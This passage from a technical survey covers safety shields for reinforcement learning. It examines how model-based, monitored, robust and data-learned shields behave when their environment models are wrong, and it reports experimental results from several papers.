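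In practice, engineers compromise on the model's accuracy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield for a car in a driving simulator. The shield used a cautious model that matched the simulator most of the time, which was enough to enforce the specification in the experiments, but the model needed tuning for each application. The correctness proof requires a model that is always right, so it matters what a shield does when its model is wrong.

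### When an observation contradicts the abstraction

It follows from the definitions of Alshiekh and colleagues that if the classic shield receives an observation that the abstraction rules out, every action leads to the paradise state. This state counts as won, so the shield permits every action. All later moves stay in the paradise state, so the shield blocks nothing for the rest of the run, even if the model was wrong only briefly.

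Suppose the tank holds 50 litres with the valve closed, and a faulty gauge shows 60 litres for one second. In the abstraction, no tank fills while its valve is closed, so this reading turns the shield off. The tank is in no danger and the gauge recovers at once, but the shield stays off. An hour later the learner can open the valve at 98 litres and flood the room, even though the pump, pipes and gauge have behaved as modelled since the fault.

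Computing the winning region requires the paradise state, but an engineer does not have to keep it in the deployed shield. The shield could instead raise an alarm, switch to a fallback, or restart the abstraction from the latest reading. Shields that only look up the current state in a table keep no record that could reveal a contradiction, so they go on blocking and permitting actions according to the false model.

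### Justified speculative control

A shield can also check its model at every step. Fulton and Platzer proposed this in 2018 and called it justified speculative control. They start from a theorem of the form Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe, proved in KeYmaera X. ModelPlex then turns the model into two arithmetic tests and proves them correct. The controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed action, and returns true if Ctrl permits the action. The model monitor takes the previous state, the action and the current state, and returns true if the equations in Plant can produce that change.

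If a car at position p and speed v accelerates at A for t seconds, the model monitor requires its new speed to be v + At and its new position to be p + vt + At²/2. For example, a car that starts at 20 metres per second and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared must be travelling at 21 metres per second after one second and be 20.5 metres further on.

At each step, the algorithm uses the model monitor to check whether the latest transition fits the model. If it does, the learner may choose only among actions that pass the controller monitor. Otherwise, it may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that a model that has just failed no longer justifies restricting the learner.

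Their main theorem assumes that the model is accurate, meaning that after every action Ctrl permits, the environment does something Plant allows. Every state the learner reaches then satisfies Safe, whatever the learning algorithm. The model monitor never returns "false" in such an environment, so the theorem does not cover the situations the monitor was added for. A related result, more useful in those situations, is that as long as the model monitor has returned "true" at every step of a run, every state so far has been safe, even if the model is wrong elsewhere.

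In a variant of the algorithm called JSCQ, the agent tries to learn its way back to the modelled part of the state space after a violation. JSCQ rewards the learner during a mismatch for reducing the distance between what it observes and what the model allows. The basic algorithm does not do this, although the paper's abstract says that the agent tries to return.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it or losing it. A Q-learner could brake, accelerate or hold its speed relative to the car in front. After training, they ran each policy from all 12,848 starting positions that allowed a safe outcome. In the perturbed runs, the simulator had a 5% chance of moving the cars 2 units closer together, which the model does not allow. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps.

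| Environment | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Perturbed | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Perturbed | Without | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The five crashes show that the guarantee no longer held, but their small number shows that a shield with a slightly wrong model can still prevent most harm. The policies were safe but performed poorly, since the car lost the one in front in 96% of the starts. JSCQ made little difference when perturbations had a probability of 5%, with 2 crashes against 3. At 50%, it had 34 against 41.

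The crash count is probably low partly because the model monitor checks each transition separately. A perturbation lifts the restriction for one decision, and the restriction returns as soon as the next transition fits the equations. A classic shield whose abstraction ruled out such perturbations would switch off at the first one and stay off. If each step had a 5% chance of a perturbation, that shield would have a 0.6% chance of still working after 100 steps.

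ModelPlex may produce a monitor that is stricter than the model and sometimes returns "false" for a transition the model allows. In this design, each such false alarm lifts the restrictions on the learner, so a stricter monitor can constrain the learner less.

### Several candidate models

An engineer may have several candidate models and know that one is right, but not which one. For example, an obstacle near a robot might stand still, move in a straight line or move in a circle. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a finite set of models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The learner may take only actions that are safe under every model still in the set. Whenever an observed transition fails a model's monitor, the program removes that model.

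Every state is provably safe if one model in the original set is accurate. The accurate model never fails its monitor, so it stays in the set, and every permitted action is safe under it. A second version of the algorithm eliminates wrong models faster by favouring safe actions for which the remaining models predict different results. If every state offers a safe action that would expose each wrong model, this version eventually eliminates all the wrong models with probability 1.

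Fulton and Platzer tested the new method on cruise control again, multiplying the car's acceleration by an unknown factor that changed from episode to episode. The new method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for justified speculative control, and it earned more reward. They build the set of candidate models using program transformations that change a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance to the equations and widening the controller's margins to match.

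Elimination works only if the candidates make different predictions, and worst-case bounds often don't. Suppose one model of the tank allows an inflow of up to 2 litres per second and another up to 3. Every inflow that fits the tighter model also fits the looser one, so the looser one stays in the set and the valve may never open above 90 litres. If the candidates are instead a pump that delivers between 1.9 and 2 litres per second and one that delivers between 2.9 and 3, a rise of 1.5 litres in a second rules out the stronger pump, because it would have raised the level by at least 1.9 litres even with a full litre flowing out.

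If the observations contradict every candidate model, the set becomes empty. Any action is then trivially safe under all remaining models, so the published program would permit every action, as a classic shield does in its paradise state.

A program can also try to correct a wrong assumption instead of choosing among prepared ones. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes its assumptions about the environment as formulas, alongside the guarantees the shield must enforce. When the environment violates an assumption at run time, a method that learns logical rules from examples repairs the specification. The repaired assumption fits what has happened so far, but the environment may still violate it later.

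### A verified model meets a simulator

Applying these monitors to somebody else's environment proved difficult. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, took on a case study in which a neural network drives a car along a highway. They proved that their controller never hits the car ahead, over trips of any length and with varying reaction times and braking power. The main part of the invariant is

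x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B)

where x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the controlled car, x₂ and v₂ those of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. The controlled car can count on braking with deceleration b, while the car ahead may brake with up to B. The inequality means that a gap remains even if both cars brake to a standstill.

The simulator supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. In the specification, braking slows the car, but in the simulator's default setting, the "brake" action lowers a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 therefore gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. Prebet and colleagues changed the setting and trained a new network that brakes, idles or accelerates directly.

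Early experiments then showed that the simulated motion still did not match the equations. With the full model monitor, justified speculative control would not have restricted the learner in most of the state space, because it does so only while the equations fit. Numerical approximation alone can cause such a mismatch. A simulator that advances in steps of a tenth of a second and holds speed constant during each step moves the accelerating car from the earlier example 20.45 metres instead of 20.5, a harmless difference that still fails an exact test.

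Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the monitor to check only whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They also widened its speed limits, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range, which would have switched the shield off again. In 1,000 runs in which the car ahead braked hard, the shielded network never crashed, while the unshielded network crashed in 99.6% of runs. The proof applies to the equations, and the relaxed monitor no longer checks whether the simulator follows them. The evidence that the shield prevents these crashes in the simulator is therefore the 1,000 runs, although Prebet and colleagues call the avoidance of the crashes provable.

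They also searched for states inside the invariant where the network itself picks an unsafe action. A verification tool found nearly 15,000 regions of such states in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Hard braking had been rare in the network's training. A second network, trained with frequent emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, yet the tool still found 11,059 unsafe regions and thousands of crashes.

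In 221 of the simulations with the second network, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. The cause was the simulator's coarse time step. A car braking from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared stops after 40 metres, but a simulation in steps of a tenth of a second can make it travel 41. These crashes disappeared with finer steps, so the error was in the simulator rather than the verified model. A model monitor only reports that the two disagree, so it cannot show which one is wrong.

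### Monitoring a model made of probabilities

If the model is probabilistic, a single step seldom contradicts it. When the model assigns a 5% chance to wind displacing a drone, three displacements in a row are suspicious but possible. The monitor therefore has to accumulate evidence over many steps, but an ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate would eventually raise a false alarm if repeated at every step.

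*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) solves this problem for robust models, which give a set or interval of possible transition probabilities instead of single values. The monitors test whether the environment's true probabilities always lie within the model's sets. If they do, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most α, however long the run.

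The monitor works like a gambler betting against the model. It starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and stakes all of it at every step. If the next state is x, it multiplies the capital by a payoff e(x), chosen in advance so that

Σ_x p(x) · e(x) ≤ 1 for every distribution p in the model's set

If the model is right, the capital cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. Kurečka and colleagues prove that for sets bounded by linear constraints, such as intervals, no monitor with the same guarantee can do better than every betting monitor.

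In the paper's example, an agent moves along a line of cells. The model gives each move a probability of success between 0.65 and 0.85, and a failed move takes the agent one cell the other way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so rightward moves succeed with probability 0.95 and leftward moves with probability 0.55. On a rightward move, the monitor can place a bet that multiplies its capital by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. Under the model, the expected multiplier is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, which is below 1, so the bet is allowed. With the real wind, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.045 per rightward move on average, and the capital reaches 20 after about 67 such moves.

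A real monitor isn't given the true probabilities, so it has to learn which bets win. With an agent that chooses left nine times out of ten, a monitor that was given them would need about 130 steps on average to detect the wind. A monitor that estimates every transition separately took about 2,100, because it had to learn the effect of the same wind in each cell. The new monitor, which averages over many betting rules and can use the cells' coordinates, took about 350. An older design that uses only the predicted probabilities cannot detect this wind if the agent chooses left and right equally often, because moves then fail 5% of the time in one direction and 45% in the other, which averages to the 25% at the centre of the model's range.

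Kurečka and colleagues tested 925 combinations of environment and model, running each one 300 times for 10,000 steps. Where the model was right, false alarms stayed below 5% in every case. To compare missed mismatches, they used the 210,221 runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. The new monitor missed 5.0% of these without using coordinates, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for the two older designs.

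The bound α limits false alarms but not missed ones, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the model is correct. The monitor also gets data only from transitions that occur. Because a good shield keeps the agent away from danger, it leaves the monitor with the least data on the transitions that matter most for safety.

### An alarm may come too late

Every model monitor must observe a transition before it can check that transition against the model. If the wind blows a drone into a building from a direction the model omits, the crash is the first evidence that the model is wrong. Statistical monitors need many transitions, and a drone may not survive 350 steps in wind that differs from the model.

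Even when there is time to act, the alarm has to trigger a useful response. In the tank with the stronger pump, closing the valve after the first second would break the three-second rule but prevent the flood. An engineer has to decide beforehand that wear on the valve matters less than a flood, and build a fallback that acts within a second. Yu likewise requires a backup controller and a condition for switching to it, as well as an alarm.

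*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies the same requirement to monitoring in general, since detecting an anomaly is useless once no safe response remains. For each assumption, it recommends specifying the signal to watch, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. It adds that gradual changes can give earlier warning than any single violation. For example, if a shield intervenes more and more often, the safety margin may be shrinking.

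### Errors in perception

The monitors described so far rely on correct readings of the state. A robot with a camera must infer the state from images, and *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) presents a shield for this case. A neural network locates the objects that matter for safety, and a controller monitor checks each proposed action against their positions. If the action is unsafe, the program replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one. The learner still works from the full image, so it can pursue rewards that depend on objects the detector ignores.

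Their safety theorem assumes an accurate model, a safe start, and that every detected position is within a distance ε of the true one. The designer allows for this error by widening the safety margins, as with the tank's inaccurate gauge. If the detector locates two objects, their errors can add up, so the gap between them may be as much as 2ε smaller than it appears.

Hunt and colleagues compared the shielded learner with an unshielded one on four simulated tasks. The table gives medians over at least four runs.

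| Task | Unsafe actions without shield | Unsafe actions with shield | Final reward without shield | Final reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect some symbols and avoid others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes that the agent can clean up for reward. The shield prevented this without any information about the reward.

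The detector learned from artificial images, made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background at random positions. This was enough for simple graphics in which objects always have the same size. On a street, the assumption about ε would be much harder to justify. The worst failure, which that assumption does not cover, is a missed obstacle. The detector reports an object only where its estimated probability is at least 0.5. An obstacle below that threshold has no position in the shield's input, so a margin around detected objects cannot protect against it.

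Hunt and colleagues use no model monitor. One that relied on the same detector would also miss the obstacle, because the robot's motion would fit the equations until the collision. Yu recommends that safety layers use partly independent evidence, which here could come from a distance sensor that works without the camera.

Hidden states cause a similar problem even when every reading is correct. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split a large environment into parts, compute a shield for each, and permit an action only if all of these shields do. For a maze of 20 by 20 cells, this method took about 27 minutes, whereas computing a single shield ran out of time. Their shields, like those in Carr's earlier work, track which states the agent could be in. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu warn that the agent may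 violate the specification if the model's transitions differ from the real ones.

Omitting a transition from the model has lasting effects because it can make the list of the agent's possible positions wrong from then on. In the maze, a move takes the agent one cell or sometimes two. If the model left out the longer move, the list could lose the agent's true position after a single two-cell move, and the shield would then decide which actions to permit based on the wrong positions. Observations would rarely reveal the error because the agent can distinguish only traps, the exit and everything else, so the first sign of it might be an observation that the agent is in a trap.

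## Shields whose model is learned from data

Computing a shield requires a model of the environment. If the learner has to gather the data for that model by exploring, it must explore before it has a shield to keep it safe. Some researchers collect the data in a simulator instead, where a crash does no harm. Others use logs from a controller that is already running, let the learner take some risks while the model is still poor, or start from rough bounds that an engineer is confident are correct. All of these methods still assume something about the environment in advance.

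### Point estimates and intervals

The simplest way to learn a transition probability is to count. If the wind displaced the delivery drone on 50 of 1,000 flights north from cell 4A, the estimate is 5%. A single number like this, called a point estimate, doesn't show how much data it came from. If the true probability is 5%, there is a 36% chance that 20 flights in a row pass without displacement, and a shield built from only those 20 flights would treat flying north from 4A as risk-free.

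An interval shows how uncertain an estimated probability is. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues give the example of an action that leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, when the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes the worst value, 30%, and blocks the action. An optimistic shield assumes 10% and permits it. A shield with a point estimate of, say, 18% would also permit it, without showing that the true risk could be well above the limit.

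A standard method for computing such intervals is due to Clopper and Pearson. If an outcome never occurred in n trials, its probability may still be as high as

1 − (τ/2)^(1/n)

where τ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. With 100 trials and τ at 0.05, this is 1 − 0.025^0.01, or about 3.6%. So after 100 flights without a crash, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the risk is below 3.6%. Bringing the figure below 1% takes 368 flights without a crash.

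A shield needs all its intervals to be right at once, so each one has to be wider. With 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, τ is 0.00005 for each transition. After the same 100 clean flights, the risk could then still be as high as 10%.

### From samples to a robust shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their robust shields from intervals of this kind. Together the intervals form a robust model, in which P(s, a) is the set of all distributions over the next states that fit the intervals. For any state that is not bad, the recursion for the lowest achievable risk becomes

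m(s) = min_a max_{p ∈ P(s, a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) · m(s′)

The agent still picks the safest action, but an imagined adversary now picks the probabilities.

Suppose the wind displaced the drone on 50 of 1,000 test flights north from 4A and on 50 of 1,000 flights east from 3A. The 95% interval for each displacement probability is 3.7% to 6.5%. Flying north from 4A is dangerous only when the wind displaces the drone, so the adversary picks 6.5%, which is the risk of that flight. Flying east from 3A leads to 4A unless the wind carries the drone to the harmless cell 4B, so the adversary picks the lowest probability, 3.7%. The risk from 3A is then 0.963 × 0.065, or about 6.3%, compared with 4.75% using the point estimates. The worst case can therefore lie at either end of an interval, and it may combine probabilities that no single wind could produce.

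The shield then tracks a risk budget, as in the method for known probabilities, except that the budget must suffice for every distribution in the set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield permits keeps the risk of the whole run within the designer's limit. They also prove that, if the recursion is solved exactly, shielding does not reduce the achievable reward below that of the best policy that is safe in the robust model. More samples narrow the intervals, which reduces the reward lost to caution.

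This guarantee contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose the limit is 1% per run and the confidence is 95%. The other 5% is the chance that the samples were misleading, not a share of the runs. If they were misleading, the risk may exceed 1% in every run. Before collecting any data, one can therefore promise only that the risk of a given run is at most about 6%, most of which comes from the chance of misleading samples. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about twice as many clean trials for the same upper limit.

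### Outcomes that never appear in the data

The upper limit on an unseen outcome's probability stays above zero for any number of trials, so data alone can never rule out that flying north from 4A sometimes ends in an unexpected place, such as inside a building two streets away. If the robust model has to allow for every such transition, each action may lead to a bad state with some small probability, and these probabilities add up over many steps.

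Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe two solutions, both of which need knowledge from outside the data. An engineer may know the graph of the environment, meaning which transitions are possible, and leave only their probabilities to be learned. Or the engineer may know a minimum probability p_min that every possible transition meets or exceeds. The program then adds up the lower limits on the probabilities of all the outcomes it has seen. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, no other outcome is possible, because its probability would have to be below p_min.

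With p_min at 1% and a single observed outcome, 368 trials are enough at 95% confidence for that one action. But to rule out a fault as rare as the tank valve sticking once in a million openings, an engineer using this method would have to set p_min at one in a million and open the valve about 3.7 million times. Setting p_min at 1% amounts to assuming that the fault doesn't exist. That assumption is hardest to justify for rare accidents, which are often the reason for having a shield.

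### How shields built on point estimates failed

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields on three tasks, each in two versions. The tasks were *Pac-Man*, a grid world with bombs, and a video-streaming task in which the agent had to keep a buffer filled without using the fast connection too often. The first shield used the true probabilities, the second used point estimates, and the other two were robust shields, one with a known graph and one with only a minimum probability. All but the first learned from between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, and the robust models had an overall confidence of 95%.

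The shield with point estimates often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate, although its learner earned high rewards. Part of the reason may be that when the shield overestimates a route's risk, it blocks the route and the learner goes elsewhere, but when it underestimates the risk of a shortcut, it allows the shortcut, and a learner seeking reward will find and use it.

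The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be computed. On a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the intervals from few samples were so wide that no shield existed. Learners using the robust shields earned less reward when samples were few, but their rewards came close to those under the true model as samples increased.

Each safety figure comes from 45 test episodes, 15 for each of three random seeds. Even if none of them had a violation, that would show only that the risk is below about 8%. This is enough testing to expose a bad shield, but the proof is better evidence that the robust shields are safe.

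The experiments avoid the circularity because the program could place a simulator in any state, including those next to a bomb, and try every action there before the learner started. A warehouse robot cannot do this with real shelves. The confidence level also accounts only for sampling error. If the simulated wind is weaker than the real wind, even a million samples will produce narrow intervals around the wrong value.

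### Learning from an existing log

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a new policy from a fixed set of data, such as a record of what an existing controller did, and does not act in the environment until the policy is finished. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a shield from such data. One established technique changes the old controller's behaviour only where the data contain enough examples and otherwise copies it. This protects performance, but the new policy will also copy anything dangerous the old controller did in rare situations.

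Galesloot and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the graph and can say which states are unsafe. They compute the intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of

√(ln(2/τ) / (2n))

on either side of the estimate. It is simple but loose. After 100 clean trials with τ at 0.05 the margin is 13.6%, and it takes about 1,400 trials to reach the 3.6% of the Clopper-Pearson interval. The shield then removes every action whose worst-case risk is too high, both from the old controller and from the choices open to the new policy. With the chosen confidence, 90% in the experiments, every action that passes the threshold is also safe enough under the true probabilities.

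Here an action is "safe enough" in the weaker sense that it passes the threshold rule, which does not limit the total risk of a run. When no action in a state passes, the shield permits those nearly as safe as the safest one, and the theorem does not cover such states.

Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four tasks. Shielding helped most when the log was short. In a *Pac-Man* maze with 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from short logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal, because there was too little data to establish that any route was safe.

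Collecting the data still involves risk. In three of the four tasks, the old controller chose actions at random half the time, and in the fourth it did so almost always. This covers dangerous states well in a simulation, but a railway would not run real trains this way. A careful controller's log contains few close calls, so the intervals stay wide in dangerous states and the new policy must stay about as cautious as the old one.

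### Updating the shield during training

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues consider a learner with neither a log nor a simulator that it can set to any state. It knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and each episode begins at the same starting point. Their adaptive shield improves along with the learner:

1. The program starts with no data, very wide intervals and a correspondingly strict shield.
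2. The learner, which uses Q-learning, acts under this shield while the program counts every transition.
3. After every 1,000 episodes, the program computes new intervals and a new shield from the counts.

By default, the shield permits an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

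This loop can stall because a robust shield blocks harmless actions that have been tried too rarely, as well as actions known to be dangerous. If the learner never takes a blocked action, it collects no data about it, and the shield keeps blocking it. The researchers therefore give the learner a 5% chance at each step of picking at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Without this, the learner tended to stop exploring once the shield had permitted one route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better routes.

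The drawback is that training has no safety guarantee. In an episode of 100 steps, the chance of at least one unshielded choice is over 99%. The default intervals also have no confidence level. They come from a method that starts with a wide interval, gives it the weight of 5 to 10 observations, and shifts it as data arrive. These intervals narrow sooner than Hoeffding's, which sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

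The researchers ran 21 configurations, each 100 times. The table compares the final policies under the default settings with those of an unshielded learner that received penalties for violations. A model checker used the true probabilities to compute the probability of an unsafe episode.

| Environment | Task | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, adaptive shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield |
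|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Keep clear of a plane that changes altitude at random | 7.3% | 8.3% | 14.36 | 14.89 |
| Antlion | Walk around a predator without slipping towards it | 9.0% | 4.5% | 6.62 | 5.27 |
| Sinkholes | Reach goals of different value among holes | 3.7% | 3.6% | 65.62 | 57.05 |
| Crossroads | Choose between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one | 40.1% | 0.0% | 9.57 | 5.12 |
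| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in | 99.2% | 3.9% | 30.35 | 8.27 |

In most environments, the adaptive shield also led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. The benefit is large where pursuing rewards leads the learner into danger, as in the last two rows, and negligible among the sinkholes. The proof that a shielded learner converges assumes that the shield stays the same, so it does not cover a shield that is updated. In three environments, the reward also dropped after an update because the learner's restrictions had changed.

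### How far ahead the shield has to look

At the crossroads, the agent chooses a road once and then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield permitted the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in a violation, the same rate as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, there were no violations.

The environment is meant to illustrate deferred risk. If the 40% risk were spread evenly over the road, each step would carry a risk of about 0.5%, and the risk over the next dozen steps would already exceed the 5% threshold. Most of the risk presumably lies in the last quarter of the road, beyond the reach of a 75-step lookahead, and by the time the shield can detect it, the agent can no longer change roads.

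In the gravity environment the change was gradual. As the lookahead rose from 6 steps to 200, unsafe episodes fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, and the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. The designer therefore also has to know in advance how long the lookahead should be. It must cover the time between the last choice that could prevent an accident and the accident itself, and more data about the transition probabilities will not make up for a lookahead that is too short.

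### A robust shield that was less safe than none

In the aircraft environment, the policy trained under the default shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, compared with 7.3% for the unshielded learner. A longer lookahead could not have helped, because episodes last only 20 steps.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues trace the result to the way robust shields treat unfamiliar states. Suppose the learner finds a manoeuvre with a true risk of 8% and repeats it until its risk interval has narrowed to between 6% and 11%. Another manoeuvre has a true risk of 4%, but the learner has seldom tried it, so its interval runs from 0% to 30%. Both exceed the 5% threshold in the worst case, so the shield falls back on the first manoeuvre, whose worst-case risk is lower. This keeps the learner on the riskier manoeuvre, and the additional data makes that manoeuvre look even safer by comparison.

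The measurements fit this explanation. The shield relied on its fallback most of the time, because the other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn. With an update every 250 episodes, 12.9% of final episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0% with an update every 2,000. An early shield, built on little data, commits the learner to whatever it found first. But late updates don't always help. In the gravity environment, they raised the share of unsafe episodes from 0% to 8.2%.

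The result is consistent with the theorems about robust shields, which concern actions whose worst-case risk is within the limit. Here there were hardly any such actions. When every available action exceeds the limit, caution about the unknown can lead a shield to choose a known danger over an untested action that is safer.

### Learning the automaton itself

The methods so far take the states and usually the possible transitions as given. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, try to learn these too. Their program records every sequence of actions and observations in a tree. It then merges positions whose recorded continuations agree, which turns the tree into a compact automaton, and computes a shield from a safety game on that automaton. The program repeats this during training as the record grows.

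Merging lets the shield generalise from one accident to similar situations. Suppose the tank's learner opens the valve at 40 litres and closes it a second later, which breaks the three-second rule. If the program has merged the position just after opening at 40 litres with the one just after opening at 60, the shield will block the same mistake at 60 litres before the learner has made it there. Too much merging can make a harmless action look dangerous, so Waga and colleagues merge two positions only if they share a long enough continuation.

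Actions that the learner has never tried count as safe, because otherwise the first shield would forbid everything. This rule reverses the direction of error that the classic abstraction relies on, which is to include more behavior than the system can produce. An automaton learned from little data leaves out almost everything the system can do, so the shield usually cannot block a type of accident until the learner has had one.

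The safety theorem makes the demanding assumption that the learned automaton can reproduce every sequence the real system can produce. Waga and colleagues argue that this will eventually hold for the behaviour the shield permits, if the learner tries every available action and episodes are long enough to reach every state. They therefore guarantee safety only in the limit. They also assume that the agent's and the environment's actions together determine the outcome, and that the program can observe both actions. To satisfy the first of these assumptions, they removed other randomness from their test environments. Someone must still define what counts as an accident and translate images or positions into a small set of symbols.

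In seven benchmarks with 30 runs each, the shield always reduced the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour, but the reduction varied widely. The number fell by about 77% in a car-racing game, but only from 6,996 to 5,623 in a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot. The final policies in that grid world were also less safe than those trained without a shield, completing 73% of test episodes safely instead of 80%. In a taxi game, the shield raised the share of safe test episodes from 57% to 100%. Because the method needs thousands of crashes to learn from, it is of little use for a machine that must not crash even once. It suits simulated training, or tasks where each failure does little harm.

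### Proofs with bounds filled in at run time

Feng and colleagues have a way to start safely and learn afterwards. They leave some quantities in a safety proof open and let the program fill in bounds on them while the system runs. In one version of their train, a command u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The engineer supplies cautious initial bounds, a lower one for θ and an upper one for φ. With B as the strongest braking command, the train can count on slowing down at a rate of at least

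θ_low · B − φ_high

and the proof shows that it stays safe for any bounds that are true. Better bounds can only make the shield more permissive.

Suppose that θ is known to be 1, B is 1 metre per second squared, and the engineer is sure that φ, perhaps the pull of a slope, is at most 0.5. At 20 metres per second, the shield has to allow 400 metres for stopping. The train now measures its acceleration 100 times, with a random error whose standard deviation σ is 0.2, and the measurements imply an average φ of 0. An upper bound that fails with probability ε is this average plus

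z_ε · σ / √n

where z_ε comes from the normal distribution and is about 4.75 for an ε of one in a million. The new bound on φ is 0.095, and the stopping distance drops to 221 metres.

The program subtracts each new bound's ε from a fixed allowance for the whole run. Unlike the risk budgets of probabilistic shields, which limit dangerous actions, this allowance limits the chance that a bound is false. When it runs out, the program stops updating the bounds, and the train continues safely with the ones it has. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of any violation during the run is at most the initial allowance.

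The proof would fail if the agent could select measurements by their values. For example, an agent that measured φ ten times and kept only the lowest reading would soon have a bound that was too low. The program therefore lets the agent decide which measurements to combine, and how much of the allowance to use, only without seeing their values. It also rejects any measurement used in an earlier control cycle, because the agent's actions since then may have depended on the result.

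Feng and colleagues tested the method on two train tasks, a robot that must find a bridge at night, and an aircraft that must avoid another. No shielded agent crashed in any of them. The unshielded aircraft crashed 987 times on average during training and 25 times in tests afterwards. Its reward was 6.7, compared with 6.6 for the adaptive shield and 4.5 for the same shield without run-time learning. The robot learned to switch on its lamp near the river and follow the bank until the bridge came into view, but it never learned to cross when the bounds were fixed.

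Exploration is safe from the first step because the engineer's initial bounds are enough to keep the train safe, though slow. But the method assumes more in advance than the others: the form of the equations, the distribution of the measurement errors, and the correctness of the initial bounds. If the track's slope varies, the engineer must also state how quickly it can change, and each bound loosens as the train moves away from where it took the measurement. The simpler version treats θ and φ as constants. If the train runs from a dry stretch onto a wet one where the brakes grip less, the bounds it inferred earlier become false, and the shield may let it accelerate when it can no longer stop in time.

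## Shields that use a learned critic instead of a model

The shields described so far all contain a model of the environment, either written by an engineer or estimated from data. A safety critic instead estimates the future risk or cost of an action without predicting the states that follow. Shields built on critics look like counterexamples to Alshiekh and colleagues' claim that a shield needs a model.

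### The argument that a model is unavoidable

Alshiekh and colleagues write that a shield needs "some approximate model of when which action is unsafe" if the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment. Their definition of safe reinforcement learning supplies a second premise, that the learner must satisfy the specification during learning as well as afterwards. The argument is then:

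1. Whether an action is safe depends on the state.
2. The learner may not violate the specification even once, including during training.
3. Therefore, somebody must supply information about which actions are unsafe in which states before training starts.

If the learner has no information about whether opening the water tank's valve at 95 litres causes a flood, it can only try it or avoid it forever. It cannot avoid every untested action, because it must choose a valve setting every second.

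But the conclusion requires less than a world model. A shield could keep the tank safe by following a card that forbids opening the valve above 93 litres or closing it below 4, and requires each setting to last three seconds. The card contains no inflow rate and does not predict the water level. An engineer would normally calculate the two limits from a model of the inflow, but the shield would not use that model. A critic is a learned version of such a card, and the argument does not explain how it can learn the limits.

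### Allowing some violations

One option is to give up the second premise. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), Castellano, Min and colleagues accept that a learner without a model cannot avoid unsafe events during training, and they prove limits on how many it needs.

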